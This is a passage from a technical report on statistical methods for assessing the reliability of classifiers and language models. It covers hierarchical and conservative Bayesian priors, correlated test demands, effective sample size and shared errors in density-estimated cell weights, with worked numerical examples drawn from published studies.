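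Sharing hyperparameters across cells assumes that the cells are exchangeable, meaning that before testing the assessor has no reason to expect any cell to be worse than another. That is doubtful for classifiers, which make most of their mistakes near the boundaries between classes. With $\mu=0.001$ and $\nu=100$, a cell with two failures in ten tests gets a posterior mean of 0.019 instead of the observed 0.2. If the cell lies on a boundary, the failures probably reflect a real weakness that the posterior mean understates. An assessor can reduce this risk by giving boundary cells and interior cells separate hyperparameters.

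The model also gives every pair of cells the same correlation, whether they are neighbours or on opposite sides of the input space. A prior whose correlations weaken with distance would be more realistic.

### Sets of priors and their envelopes

An assessor who cannot defend one prior can instead use a set of priors and report how far the answers differ. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, combine this with a hierarchical model. They divide a language model's work into domains, such as coding and reasoning, and each domain into subdomains, for which they use benchmark datasets. The weights of the subdomains and domains represent how often users bring each kind of task.

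Subdomains in the same domain share $\mu$ and $\nu$, where $\mu$ here is the average probability of success. The prior for $\mu$ is a beta distribution and the prior for $\nu$ is a gamma distribution. The assessor gives a range for each of the four parameters of these distributions. Different domains are independent. An assessor who doubts this independence can place two domains under a new, larger domain so that they share hyperparameters too.

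Such ranges can include priors the assessor didn't intend. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues translate the belief that reliability is between 0.8 and 0.9 into Beta($a$, $b$) priors for $\mu$ with $a$ from 8 to 18 and $b$ from 2 to 4. But $a=8$ and $b=4$ give a prior mean of 0.67, which is below the intended range and so errs on the cautious side. However, their calculations try only a sample of parameter combinations, 160 per domain in the standard setup, so the reported envelope can miss the most extreme priors in the set.

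To find a credible bound that holds under every prior in a set, the assessor has to calculate the bound for each prior and take the highest. Suppose a system fails three times in ten tests, and the set contains every Beta($\alpha$, $\beta$) prior with both parameters between 1 and 3. The highest 95% bound is 0.645. The posterior means run from 4/14 to 6/14, or 0.29 to 0.43. (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues use the same numbers for a coin and report 0.31 to 0.38, which leaves out the corners of the set.) The upper end, 0.43, is easy to mistake for a credible bound, but it is only the highest best guess under any of these priors and does not allow for the small number of tests.

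The difference matters in their comparison of methods on simulated data. The true failure probability was 0.4140, and the data consisted of 1,900 test results from four subdomains. Converted from success to failure probabilities, their results with the correct weights were:

| Method | Posterior median | Upper end of 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Independent uniform priors | 0.4218 | 0.4514 |
| Hierarchical model with a set of priors | 0.4184 to 0.4262 | 0.4554 |

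The envelope of medians does not contain the true value, although the widest 90% interval does. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues suggest that cautious decision-makers use the highest median as a worst-case estimate. But under the prior that produces this median, the failure probability has a 50% chance of being higher. A 95% credible bound that covers all the sampled priors is 0.4554.

The experiment cannot show whether the method solves the problem of many cells, because independent uniform priors do little harm with four subdomains and at least 100 tests in each. A set of priors alone does not solve it. For 1,000 independent cells with ten successful tests each, the Beta($\alpha$, $\beta$) priors above give an envelope of posterior means from 0.071 to 0.214, far above the exact bound of 0.0003, because every prior in the set treats the cells as independent. Sharing $\mu$ and $\nu$ across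 cells solves the problem, and the envelope then shows how much the answer depends on their priors.

### The worst prior that fits the assessor's beliefs

In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states a few beliefs they can defend and then finds the least favourable prior consistent with them. This prior is usually for the overall pfd, so the assessor does not need one for each cell.

The earlier expert was 99% sure that a pfd is below 0.001, and the worst-case probability of failure on the next demand was 0.011 before any tests. If the system then handles 1,000 independent demands without failure, that probability falls to 0.001004. The successes rule out a system that always fails, so the new worst case puts the remaining 1% of belief on a pfd of about 0.002, which is high enough to raise the probability of failure but low enough to make 1,000 successes believable. More successes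 cannot take the worst-case probability below 0.001, because the worst-case prior puts the other 99% of belief at exactly that value.

The worst prior also depends on the question. If the expert asks how sure to be, after the same 1,000 successes, that the pfd is at most 0.001, the worst case puts the doubtful 1% only just above 0.001. The tests cannot distinguish that value from 0.001, so the expert's confidence stays at 99%. To gain confidence in a credible bound, the expert needs to justify at least one more belief, such as a probability that the pfd is below 0.0001.

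Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, solve the general case in which the assessor divides the possible pfds into intervals and gives each a probability. They look for the lowest probability that the software will handle the next $m$ demands correctly, given its past successes and failures. They prove that the worst prior needs only one point in each interval, which turns a search over all distributions into a search for a few numbers. When the software has not failed, one critical pfd, $y_*$, determines where these points go:

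- Intervals below $y_*$ have their probability at the upper end.
- Intervals above $y_*$ have it at the lower end, since successful tests would largely rule out anything higher.
- The interval that contains $y_*$ has its probability at $y_*$ itself.

The assessor does not have to believe that the pfd can take only these few values. As they divide the range into finer intervals, the worst-case result approaches that of an ordinary Bayesian analysis with a complete prior.

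To show how much a complete prior can add, Salako and Muhammad compare the uniform prior with an assessor who agrees with it at only two points. This assessor gives a probability of $10^{-6}$ to a pfd below $10^{-6}$, and $10^{-4}$ to a pfd below $10^{-4}$. The table gives the number of demands, including any failures, needed to support each claim.

| Claim | Failures so far | Uniform prior | Worst-case prior |
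|---|---|---|---|
| 99% probability of no failure in the next 46 demands | 0 | 4,602 | 46,861 |
| 99% probability of no failure in the next 46 demands | 1 | 9,229 | 52,320 |
| 82% probability of no failure in the next 1,000 demands | 0 | 4,602 | 51,882 |

When testing finds no failures, the worst-case prior requires ten or eleven times as many demands as the uniform prior. The uniform prior spreads most of its probability over high pfds, which successful tests quickly eliminate. For the claim about 46 demands, the worst-case prior puts nearly all its probability at a pfd of about 0.00024. At that pfd, the software can pass thousands of tests and still be too unreliable. The 4,602 demands are therefore enough only if the assessor can defend the shape of the uniform prior as well as these two points.

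After a failure, the assessor's beliefs must cover at least three intervals. With only two, the worst-case probability of future success is zero, however many demands the software has handled. Even three intervals may not be enough. For the claim about the next 46 demands, the assessor must give some probability to a pfd below about 0.0002. Otherwise, no number of successes will make up for one failure. Salako and Muhammad defend this result, arguing that it shows which unfavourable claims the evidence cannot rule out.

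Their calculation assumes that successive demands are independent, and even small departures from independence can affect the result. It also requires test demands that are drawn from the operational profile and have known correct answers. If an assessor used cell tests labelled by majority vote, the result would be a worst case over priors but would not account for wrong labels.

### Dependence between cells and untested cells

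The methods make different assumptions about dependence between cells, and these decide what an assessor concludes about a cell that nobody has tested.

| Method | Dependence between cells | Expected failure probability of an untested cell |
|---|---|---|
| Separate beta priors | None | The prior mean, which is 0.5 for a uniform prior |
| Shared hyperparameters | The same for every pair of cells | Close to the average of the tested cells |
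| Hierarchical model with a set of priors | Within a domain but not between domains | A range of values based on tested cells in the same domain |
| Conservative inference on the overall pfd | No assumption | No separate estimate |

Suppose 5% of demands fall in untested cells, and the tested cells suggest an average failure probability of 0.0001. With separate uniform priors, the untested cells add 0.025 to the estimated pmi. With shared hyperparameters they add 0.000005, although the exact bound would have to allow for the full 0.05. The low figure is reasonable if the assessor chose which cells to test at random. If the untested cells were left out because nobody had images of fog or darkness, the classifier probably does worse there, and the assessor should not apply an estimate from cells in clear daylight.

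## Check whether successive demands are independent

Conservative Bayesian inference and the exact binomial bound both treat each successful demand as independent evidence. In operation, demands often arrive in groups, such as the frames from one drive, and a classifier tends to get most of a group right or most of it wrong. Ten thousand correct frames may then provide no more evidence than a few hundred independent ones.

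### Where the assumption matters

The pmi $\lambda$ does not depend on the order of the demands. If every demand follows the same operational profile, the expected number of failures in $N$ demands is $N\lambda$, however strongly the outcomes are correlated. The observed share of failures also approaches $\lambda$ in the long run, as long as the correlation fades over time. Dong and colleagues describe $\lambda$ as a frequency among independently selected inputs, but the integral that defines it does not require independence. The cell tests do not require independent demands either, because the computer draws each test point separately.

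Independence matters when an assessor tests the classifier on real demands. If failures cluster, a classifier with a high pmi $\lambda$ is more likely to pass $n$ demands than the binomial model's $(1-\lambda)^n$, so the binomial upper bound on the pmi is too low.

Independence also matters for the cell weights. Dong and colleagues fit a density to the data and suggest calculating its variance with a bootstrap, which resamples the data many times and refits the density each time. Resampling single points treats them as independent. Suppose 1,000 logged demands come from a few voyages and carry only as much information as 100 independent ones. In the earlier example with four cells and Bayesian priors, uncertainty about the weights would then account for about a quarter of the variance instead of 3%.

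Assessors also use independence to turn a pmi into the chance of handling $N$ demands without a failure, $(1-\lambda)^N$. With a pmi of 0.001 and 1,000 demands, this chance is 37%. Now suppose the pmi is still 0.001, but each failure has a 90% chance of being followed by another on the next demand. Failures then come in runs of about ten, and the chance of 1,000 demands without a failure rises to 90%.

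For a known pmi, the formula therefore underestimates the chance of surviving without any failure, and greatly underestimates the chance of a long run of failures. The chance that ten given frames in a row are all wrong is $10^{-30}$ under independence but about 0.0004 with the clustering. The second figure is the relevant one for a robot that can ignore one wrong frame but not ten in a row.

### One frame per object

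Dong and colleagues count only the first frame of each object, so a robot that films a pipe for three seconds adds one demand instead of perhaps 90. The number of demands then equals the number of encounters, which is much closer to the amount of evidence. However, the pmi then covers only first frames, when the object may still be small or half hidden. It does not measure how often the classifier corrects an error a second later, or how long an error lasts.

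First frames can still depend on one another. Two objects in the same scene share lighting and background. Fog or silt can affect every encounter on a voyage, and a scratched lens can affect every one until someone replaces it. Zhao gives a similar warning about road tests, where adjacent miles share routes, weather and traffic.

Dong and colleagues built a simulated water tank for their underwater robot and put six objects in it, including a pipe, an oil barrel and a docking cage. A thousand missions could produce 6,000 first frames, all showing the same six objects. Those frames can support a claim about this tank, because the robot will keep meeting those objects there. But for a claim about other sites with other barrels and pipes, they are a sample of only six objects, no matter how many missions are run.

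### Effective sample size for grouped demands

The variance inflation factor measures the loss of information. Suppose the data consist of equal groups of $b$ demands, and any two outcomes in the same group have correlation $\rho$. Each outcome is then correlated with $b-1$ others, and the variance of the observed failure rate is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\bigl[1+(b-1)\rho\bigr]$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single outcome and $n$ is the total number of demands. The factor in brackets is the variance inflation factor, and dividing $n$ by it gives the effective sample size. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces the formula to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on surveys, and defines $\rho$ as the share of the total variance that lies between groups.

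Take 10,000 frames from 100 drives, with a correlation of 0.3 within each drive. The factor is $1+99\times0.3=30.7$, which leaves about 326 effective observations.

| Drives | Frames per drive | Total frames | Effective observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 270 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 326 |
| 100 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 333 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 2,703 |

Recording more frames on the same drives soon stops helping. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) derives a similar limit for human ratings of language models: the effective sample size of one group of correlated judgements cannot exceed $1/\rho$, however many are collected. An assessor who can record 10,000 frames should spread them over as many drives as possible.

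If the groups differ in size, the average size is often a good enough value for $b$, but it overstates the effective sample size when a few groups are very large. Suppose 50 of the 100 drives have 20 frames each and the other 50 have 180, so the average is still 100. The correct value of $b$ is the sum of the squared group sizes divided by the total number of frames, which is 164. Using it reduces the effective sample size from 326 to about 200.

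Both $b$ and $\rho$ can be large in practice. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of language models on industrial maintenance, generates about 45 questions from each rule. The correlation within rules is about 0.9, so the variance inflation factor is about 40 and the benchmark is equivalent to only 127 to 133 independent questions. A small $\rho$ can also matter when $b$ is large. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compares pairs of models on a benchmark with about 859 questions per subject. For one pair, a correlation of only 0.036 within subjects multiplies the variance by 31.5.

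### When none of the frames fail

If the classifier labels all 10,000 frames correctly, the effective sample size of 326 gives a 95% upper bound of $1-0.05^{1/326}\approx0.0091$, about 30 times the binomial bound of 0.0003 for 10,000 independent frames. However, the correlation describes only the variance, and the chance of seeing no failures also depends on how failures are spread over the drives.

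| Assumption about frames from the same drive | 95% upper bound on the pmi |
|---|---|
| Independent | 0.0003 |
| Correlation 0.3, with failure rates of drives following a beta distribution | 0.0032 |
| Correlation 0.3, with the least favourable spread of failures | 0.0090 |
| No assumption | 0.0295 |

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends the beta model for groups of related prompts. Its upper bound is smaller than the one from the effective sample size, because the model assumes that many drives have a small failure rate, which 100 frames would probably reveal. In the least favourable case, the classifier never fails on 97% of drives but mislabels about 31% of the frames on the rest. The effective sample size gives almost the same bound as this case. Using the effective sample size is therefore reasonable if the assessor can justify a value of $\rho$.

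A log without failures cannot supply that value, because all its outcomes are the same. The last row of the table avoids the problem by treating drives like the randomly sampled image regions discussed earlier, so 100 drives without a failure count as 100 independent successes. This requires the drives to be representative, independent of one another, and equal in number of frames.

### Doubt about independence as part of the prior

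Kizito Salako and Xingyu Zhao studied an assessor who believes that demands are probably independent but is not certain. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, describe the software with a model that Jerome Klotz published in 1973. It has two unknowns, the pfd $p$ and the probability $r$ that a failure is followed by another failure. If $r=p$, the demands are independent. If $r$ is higher, failures cluster and so do successes. If it is lower, the two alternate more often than chance would produce. The probability that $n$ demands all succeed is

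$$(1-p)\left(1-\frac{(1-r)\,p}{1-p}\right)^{n-1}$$

For small $p$, $n$ successes are therefore worth about $n(1-r)$ independent ones. With $r=0.9$, 100,000 successful demands count as about 10,000. With $r=1$ they count as almost nothing, because the first outcome decides all the others, so software with a pfd of 0.0001 would pass any number of tests with probability 0.9999.

The assessor needs a joint prior for $p$ and $r$ but does not have to specify all of it. In this first study, the assessor gives a complete prior for the pfd and the probabilities that successive outcomes are positively correlated and negatively correlated. Salako and Zhao find the least favourable joint prior that fits these beliefs. It places the probability of positive correlation at $r=1$ and at pfds above the required bound, where unreliable software can pass every test.

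Their example uses a target from the assessment of the Sizewell B reactor, a pfd of $10^{-4}$. They try three priors whose mean equals the target, which give the target a prior probability of 60%, 63% and 83%, and allow a 5% chance of each kind of correlation. If the assessor assumes independence, confidence that the software meets the target rises towards certainty as it passes more tests. If the assessor allows for correlation, confidence rises at first and then falls towards zero under all three priors.

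The fall comes entirely from the possibility of positive correlation. The possibility of negative correlation has no visible effect, because software whose failures alternate with successes would have failed during a long test.

### How long failure-free testing helps

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, no longer require a complete prior for the pfd. In one example, the assessor is 75% sure that the pfd is at most $10^{-5}$ and wants confidence that it is at most $10^{-4}$. Their formula gives these results if the assessor also sees a 5% chance of positive correlation:

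| Failure-free demands | Confidence assuming independence | Confidence with 5% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 88% | 85% |
| 35,000 | 98.6% | 90% |
| 100,000 | Above 99.9% | 85% |
| 300,000 | Above 99.9% | 43% |

Up to about 35,000 demands, passing the tests is mainly evidence against software that has a pfd above $10^{-4}$ and fails independently. After that, it also becomes evidence against software with a lower pfd. Software with a pfd of $10^{-5}$ has only a 5% chance of passing 300,000 independent demands, while perfectly correlated software is almost certain to pass them. A longer run without failures therefore increasingly supports the unfavourable explanation, that the results are correlated.

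The result changes if the software might be fault-free, because such software also passes every test. Salako and Zhao consider a reactor protection system simple enough for an assessor to be 70% sure that it has no faults. More successes then always increase confidence, but never to certainty. With a 5% chance of positive correlation, confidence in a pfd below $10^{-4}$ cannot exceed about 93%.

The effect on a published bound can be abrupt. After 100,000 failure-free demands, the formula gives these 99% upper bounds on the pfd:

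| Prior probability of positive correlation | 70% sure of no faults | 70% sure of a pfd of at most $10^{-5}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000037 | 0.000047 |
| 0.1% | 0.000039 | 0.000052 |
| 0.25% | 0.000042 | 0.000080 |
| 0.35% | 0.000044 | 0.26 |
| 1% | 0.29 | None below 0.5 |

For the case with a probability of 0.35% and no possibility of perfection, Salako and Zhao report a bound of 0.1 instead of 0.26. Even 0.1 is about 2,000 times the bound under independence. The bound jumps because tests barely reduce the probability of perfectly correlated software, so an assessor can reach 99% confidence only if that probability was small enough before testing.

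Independence therefore hardly matters for this system if the doubt is a tenth of a percent, or if testing is still short. High prior confidence in the software also keeps the two results close for longer. For a classifier, the last column is usually the relevant one. Because driving software relies on imperfect machine learning, Salako and Zhao do not expect it to be fault-free, and few assessors would give a camera classifier a 70% chance of never making a mistake.

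### Why a few failures can help

The same study finds that a few failures can justify more confidence in a system than no failures would. Perfectly correlated software either always succeeds or always fails, so a record with both outcomes rules out perfect correlation. The least favourable prior must then use a value of $r$ below 1, and further successes are again evidence against unreliable software. Salako and Zhao show this for self-driving cars, with a target of one fatal event per 100 million miles. Confidence in the target approaches certainty after a few early failures and enough further miles, but eventually falls if there are no failures.

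Each additional failure greatly increases the number of successful miles required, and consecutive failures increase it further. If the failures are isolated and the assessor's prior probability of positive correlation was at least as high as that of the system meeting its engineering goal, the worst-case confidence in the target is zero, however many miles follow.

In practice, perfect correlation represents problems that an assessor can investigate, such as Salako and Zhao's examples of test cases that are all too easy and an oracle that misses failures. A real failure in the record is evidence that the tests can trigger failures and that the oracle detects them. The assessor can get some of the same evidence without waiting for a real failure, by giving the oracle answers that are known to be wrong. Such evidence stops the fall in confidence only if it puts a low enough limit on $r$. For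 the assessor who is 75% sure of a pfd of at most $10^{-5}$ and wants to show $10^{-4}$, a limit of 0.8 would keep confidence rising. With a limit of 0.99, confidence would still fall eventually, because software with a pfd just above $10^{-4}$ and such strongly clustered failures would pass a long test more often than software with a pfd of $10^{-5}$ and independent failures.

The Klotz model assumes that each outcome depends only on the previous one and that the strength of this dependence never changes. So it cannot represent a classifier that does worse every winter, or a drive on which all pairs of frames are equally correlated, whether seconds or an hour apart.

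### Nine substances, ten runs each

In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) give a small example with real data, in which the groups are repeated runs of the same input. They tested language models that read web pages from the European Chemicals Agency and list the official hazard statements for a substance. An answer counted as correct only if the list matched exactly. Each of three models processed nine substances ten times, and three of the 270 calls were lost to server errors.

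They analysed the results with the hierarchical model and set of priors from Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues. First they treated each run as an independent demand. Then they treated each substance as one demand, and counted it as a failure if the tested model failed on most of that substance's runs. Each envelope below is the range of posterior mean failure probabilities over the set of priors.

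| System | Failed runs | Failed substances | Envelope by run | Envelope by substance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 90 | 0 of 9 | 0.0005 to 0.0361 | 0.0038 to 0.3351 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 7 of 87 | 1 of 9 | 0.0822 to 0.1263 | 0.1187 to 0.4177 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30 of 90 | 3 of 9 | 0.3390 to 0.3769 | 0.3265 to 0.5636 |
| Majority vote of the three, calculated | | | 0.0357 to 0.0620 | 0.0484 to 0.4066 |

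Analysing by substance instead of by run raises the upper end of the envelope for GPT-5-mini, the best single model, more than ninefold. At that upper end, the chance of ten future demands without a failure falls from 69% to under 2%. GPT-5-mini looks more reliable than the majority vote when the data are analysed by run, because their envelopes barely overlap, but by substance the overlap is too large to tell which is more reliable.

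The first analysis was too confident because failures clustered by substance. Qwen2.5-VL-3B failed on all ten runs for three substances and on none for the other six, so the nine runs after the first added no information. All seven of Gemini-2.5-Flash's failures came from one substance. Tunctürk and colleagues put the effective sample size of the whole experiment between 9 and 267, and say that the envelopes by run are probably too narrow.

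*GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, avoids the same error. It has 225 scenarios and 6,750 runs, at a setting where a model gives almost identical answers in repeated runs of a scenario. Treating all the runs as independent would make the standard errors about 5.5 times too small.

The wider envelopes are ranges of posterior means, so even they leave out sampling error. For a model that passes all nine substances, the exact 95% upper bound is 0.28. That bound assumes a random sample of substances, but Tunctürk and colleagues chose theirs ad hoc. Repeated runs help measure how much a model's answers vary on the same input, but a claim about new substances requires testing more substances.

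### Checks on logged demands

An assessor can look for dependence in any log that records the outcome of each demand.

1. **Keep the original order and the groups.** The log should give the time, drive, object, sensor, software version and any reset for each demand. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, print an invented log from a safety monitor in a car. Over six consecutive entries, the distance to an object shrinks steadily from 24.6 to 20.9 metres, so the entries probably belong to one approach. Selecting a single speed band removes one of them but leaves the others, which still depend on each other. Salako and Muhammad treat such entries as independent, and acknowledge that this is an approximation at best.

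2. **Count the failures that directly follow a failure.** If 50 failures were scattered at random over 10,000 demands, the expected number of such pairs would be about 0.25. Five or more would occur by chance about four times in a million. A log with only four failures can still reveal clustering if two of them are adjacent, but the absence of such a pair would prove little.

3. **Calculate the correlation for several kinds of group.** Frames can share an object, a drive, a day or a site. An analysis by drive treats two drives in the same fog as independent, so the assessor should also try days and sites, and use the grouping with the smallest effective sample size. With few groups, the estimate of $\rho$ is itself uncertain. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* gives this warning about its 14 subjects. Repeating the calculation with a higher $\rho$ shows how much the bound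 depends on it.

4. **Calculate the standard error in two ways.** The variance inflation factor assumes that all pairs within a group are equally correlated. The alternative is to subtract the overall failure rate from each outcome, add up the differences within each drive, square these sums, add the squares, and divide by $n^2$. The square root of the result is a standard error that allows any pattern of correlation within drives. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) recommends comparing the two approaches, because a disagreement suggests that some pairs are more strongly correlated than others.

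5. **If there are almost no failures, look at near misses.** The classifier's score for the correct label minus its highest score for a wrong one varies even when every answer is correct. If this margin drops for whole drives at a time, failures will probably cluster too. The correlation between margins is not a substitute for $\rho$, since rare failures are usually less correlated than the margins are.

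6. **Resample whole drives when estimating the weights.** A bootstrap that draws complete drives shows how much the weights would change with a different set of drives. The same applies to choosing the bandwidth of a kernel density estimate by cross-validation, which fits the density to part of the data and checks it on the rest. If nearly identical frames end up in both parts, a bandwidth that is far too small will look best.

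## Find the errors that cells share

Resampling whole drives estimates the uncertainty in the weights more accurately, but the published variance formula still treats the cells' errors as independent. Dong and colleagues assume this independence largely for tractability and concede that it is "hard to justify in practice". They argue that earlier models with partitions also assume it, and that such models remain useful.

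The precedent is weaker than it looks because the earlier models divided the input space into fewer, larger parts, and a shared error does more damage when more parts share it. Five years after the first version of the method, Zhao himself listed "independence assumptions can dominate the evidence" among the lessons of software reliability.

How much harm the assumption does depends on where an error comes from.

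| Source of error | Cells that share it | Treatment in the published variances |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of test points | None | Counted correctly |
| Limited data behind the density estimate | Nearby cells most strongly | Counted as a separate error in each cell, or left out for images |
| Smoothing in the density estimate | All, by different amounts | Left out |
| Labels by majority vote | Neighbouring empty cells | Left out |
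| Uniform inputs within cells | All | Left out |
| Rare-event sampler | All image regions | Left out |
| Image decoder | All image regions | Left out |

### Similar cells can have independent errors

Neighbouring cells along a class boundary usually have similar failure probabilities, but that alone does not make the errors in their estimates correlated. Suppose two such cells both have a true failure probability of 0.3, and the assessor tests 5,000 random points in each. Each estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.0065. If the first estimate is 0.307, the second is no more likely to be too high, because the computer drew its points separately. For well-tested cells, it is therefore right to treat the sampling errors, which account for part of the variance, as independent.

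Similarity between cells starts to matter when the assessor uses results from one cell to judge another, as with a joint prior. Suppose two cells' failure probabilities each have a prior standard deviation of 0.1, and their prior correlation is 0.9. Under a normal approximation, the correlation falls to 0.83 after ten tests in each cell and to 0.02 after 5,000. In a group of 1,000 such cells with 5,000 tests each, the remaining correlation raises the variance of the total by only about 4%. With ten or fewer tests per cell, much of the answer still depends on the prior, so an assessor who leaves out the correlation will be overconfident about the total, as happened earlier with separate vague priors.

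Untested cells are the extreme case of shared error. For images, Zhao and colleagues suggest testing the heaviest cells until they cover, say, 99% of demands. The assessor then gives the remaining cells either a failure probability of 1 or an average taken from the tested ones. The average is likely to be optimistic, since the untested cells contain the rarest inputs. This error does not shrink with more untested cells, because they all get the same guess.

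### One density estimate supplies every weight

The errors in the weights are a different matter, because one set of data points determines all of them. Write $K_h$ for a Gaussian bump with bandwidth $h$. The density estimate at a point $x$ is the average of $K_h(x-X_j)$ over the $n$ data points, and for independent data points the covariance between the estimates at $x$ and $y$ is

$$\frac{1}{n}\Bigl(\mathbb{E}\bigl[K_h(x-X)\,K_h(y-X)\bigr]-\mathbb{E}\bigl[K_h(x-X)\bigr]\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[K_h(y-X)\bigr]\Bigr)$$

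For Gaussian bumps, the first product simplifies. If $d$ is the distance between $x$ and $y$, and $m$ is the point halfway between them, then

$$K_h(x-X)\,K_h(y-X)=e^{-d^2/4h^2}\,K_h(m-X)^2$$

The exponential factor measures how much the same data points influence both estimates. In the running example, the bandwidth is 0.2 and neighbouring cell centres are 0.004 apart. The factor is therefore $e^{-0.0001}\approx0.9999$, so two neighbouring weights are almost the same estimate.

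The second product in the covariance reduces the correlation and makes it negative for distant cells. The last column below gives the correlation for a flat profile and pairs of points placed symmetrically about the centre of the square.

| Distance | Cells apart | Shared factor | Correlation of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 1 | 0.9999 | 0.9998 |
| 0.1 | 25 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| 0.2 | 50 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
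| 0.5 | 125 | 0.21 | −0.32 |

Collecting more data makes all the weights more accurate, but it doesn't change these correlations if the bandwidth stays the same, because $n$ cancels. The number of cells doesn't affect them either, so a finer partition only produces more weights with nearly the same error.

The same problem arises in density estimation. To construct confidence bands that cover a whole curve at once, *Local Regression Distribution Estimators* (2020) first estimates the covariance between every pair of points. The bootstrap that Dong and colleagues suggest would also give the covariances, but they use it only to calculate a variance at each point.

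### A thousand cells along a boundary

Suppose a classifier fails only in 1,000 cells along a class boundary. Each has a weight of 0.000016 and a failure probability of 0.3, so together they contribute 0.0048 to the pmi, close to the published estimate for the running example. Suppose also that each weight has a standard error of 5%. For one cell, this gives an error of

$$0.05\times0.000016\times0.3=0.00000024$$

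If the 1,000 errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the standard deviation of the total is $\sqrt{1000}$ times this figure, or about 0.0000076. If all the weights are too high or too low together, the errors don't cancel, and the standard deviation is 1,000 times this figure, or 0.00024.

For correlations in between, the variance inflation factor for 1,000 equal cells is $1+999\rho$.

| Correlation $\rho$ between weight errors | Variance inflation factor | Standard deviation of the pmi | Margin at 97.5% confidence |
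|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.0000076 | 0.000015 |
| 0.01 | 11 | 0.000025 | 0.000049 |
| 0.1 | 101 | 0.000076 | 0.00015 |
| 0.3 | 301 | 0.00013 | 0.00026 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.00024 | 0.00047 |

A correlation of 0.01 would be hard to notice in any one pair of cells, yet it more than triples the margin. The correlation in this example is much higher, averaging about 0.3 over all pairs of boundary cells when the boundary runs straight across the middle of the square and the profile is flat. If the boundary cells lie in a short stretch, the average is closer to 1.

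A 5% error in the weights is plausible. With a flat profile and a bandwidth of 0.2, about 440 data points would give an error of that size near the centre of the square. With 5,000 tests in each of the 1,000 cells, the random choice of test points would contribute a standard deviation of only 0.0000033. At a correlation of 0.3, the weights contribute about forty times as much, so more computing time would reduce only the smaller error.

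### When the errors in the weights cancel

Shared errors can also make the pmi more certain than independence suggests. The weights must sum to one, so if some are too high, others must be too low. If every cell has the same failure probability $\lambda_0$, the pmi is

$$\sum_i \mathrm{Op}_i\,\lambda_0=\lambda_0\sum_i \mathrm{Op}_i=\lambda_0$$

Errors in the weights then have no effect, provided the assessor has rescaled the estimated weights to sum to one. The independence formula still adds a variance for each weight.

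This overstatement is usually small. For 62,500 equal cells with 5% errors in their weights, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.02% of the pmi, when the correct value is zero.

The result is similar when the assessor counts demands in each cell without smoothing. In the earlier example with four cells, weights from 1,000 recorded demands contribute a standard deviation of 0.000140 to the pmi if we treat the weights as independent. The correct figure is 0.000135, because a demand counted in one cell cannot also count in another. Assuming independence is therefore slightly cautious for plain counts. With smoothing, the same assumption understates the standard deviation, because smoothing spreads each data point over thousands of neighbouring cells.

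Errors in the cell weights matter more when the failures sit close together, because the whole estimate then depends on the weight of one region. When the failures are scattered evenly over the input space, some of their cells have weights that are too high and others have weights that are too low, so the errors can offset each other.

### Do classifier errors cluster?

Recent work on testing neural networks mostly finds that they do, though the strength of the effect varies a lot between datasets. In *TopoMap*, De Vita, Humbatova and Tonella (2025) grouped test inputs by their features without looking at the network under test. They then planted faults in networks by altering the training, for example by removing some training data. They retrained each network 20 times with and without the fault, and looked for inputs that the faulty versions got wrong more often.

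De Vita and colleagues divided MNIST into 90 clusters and found that a few clusters, together holding 2.5% of the test images, were enough on average to expose a fault. About 25% of the images in those clusters helped expose the fault, compared with 8.5% in a random selection of the same size. Part of this difference arises because they ranked the clusters by their results on the same images. With 90 equal clusters and a base rate of 8.5%, the worst two or three would reach about 15% by chance, which is still well below the observed 25%.

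On CIFAR-10 the difference was much smaller, 57% against 48%. For one regression dataset, random inputs exposed the faults almost as reliably as the chosen clusters. De Vita and colleagues attribute this to failures on many unrelated inputs. Planted faults may also be more local than the ordinary mistakes of a finished classifier.

The rate of ordinary mistakes also differs greatly between recognisable groups. *CB-SLICE* (2026) reports results for a standard network on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The network was 99.8% accurate for women wearing lipstick and 95.1% for women without it, so its error rate was about 25 times as high in the second group. A network that classifies images using named visual concepts was 98.3% accurate for the first group and 68.4% for the second.

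Recording conditions can do the same. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) tested one classifier on military vehicles cropped from three videos. Its accuracy depended on video quality and was 81% on the first video, 45% on the second and 88% on the third. If each video had supplied the same number of images, differences between videos would account for about 17% of the variance in the outcomes. Three videos are too few to estimate that share well, but even a much smaller share would matter for groups of this size.

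Two studies looked more directly at what happens near a known failure. *Where World Models Break* (2026) searched for starting conditions that cause errors in networks that predict the course of a simulated task. New conditions close to the worst ones also produced larger errors than new conditions close to average or random ones. Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026), in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, mapped the failures of agents trained by trial and error and found both solid blocks and isolated points. These studies support the general idea of failure regions, but neither tested classifiers, so they don't show how large such regions are for images.

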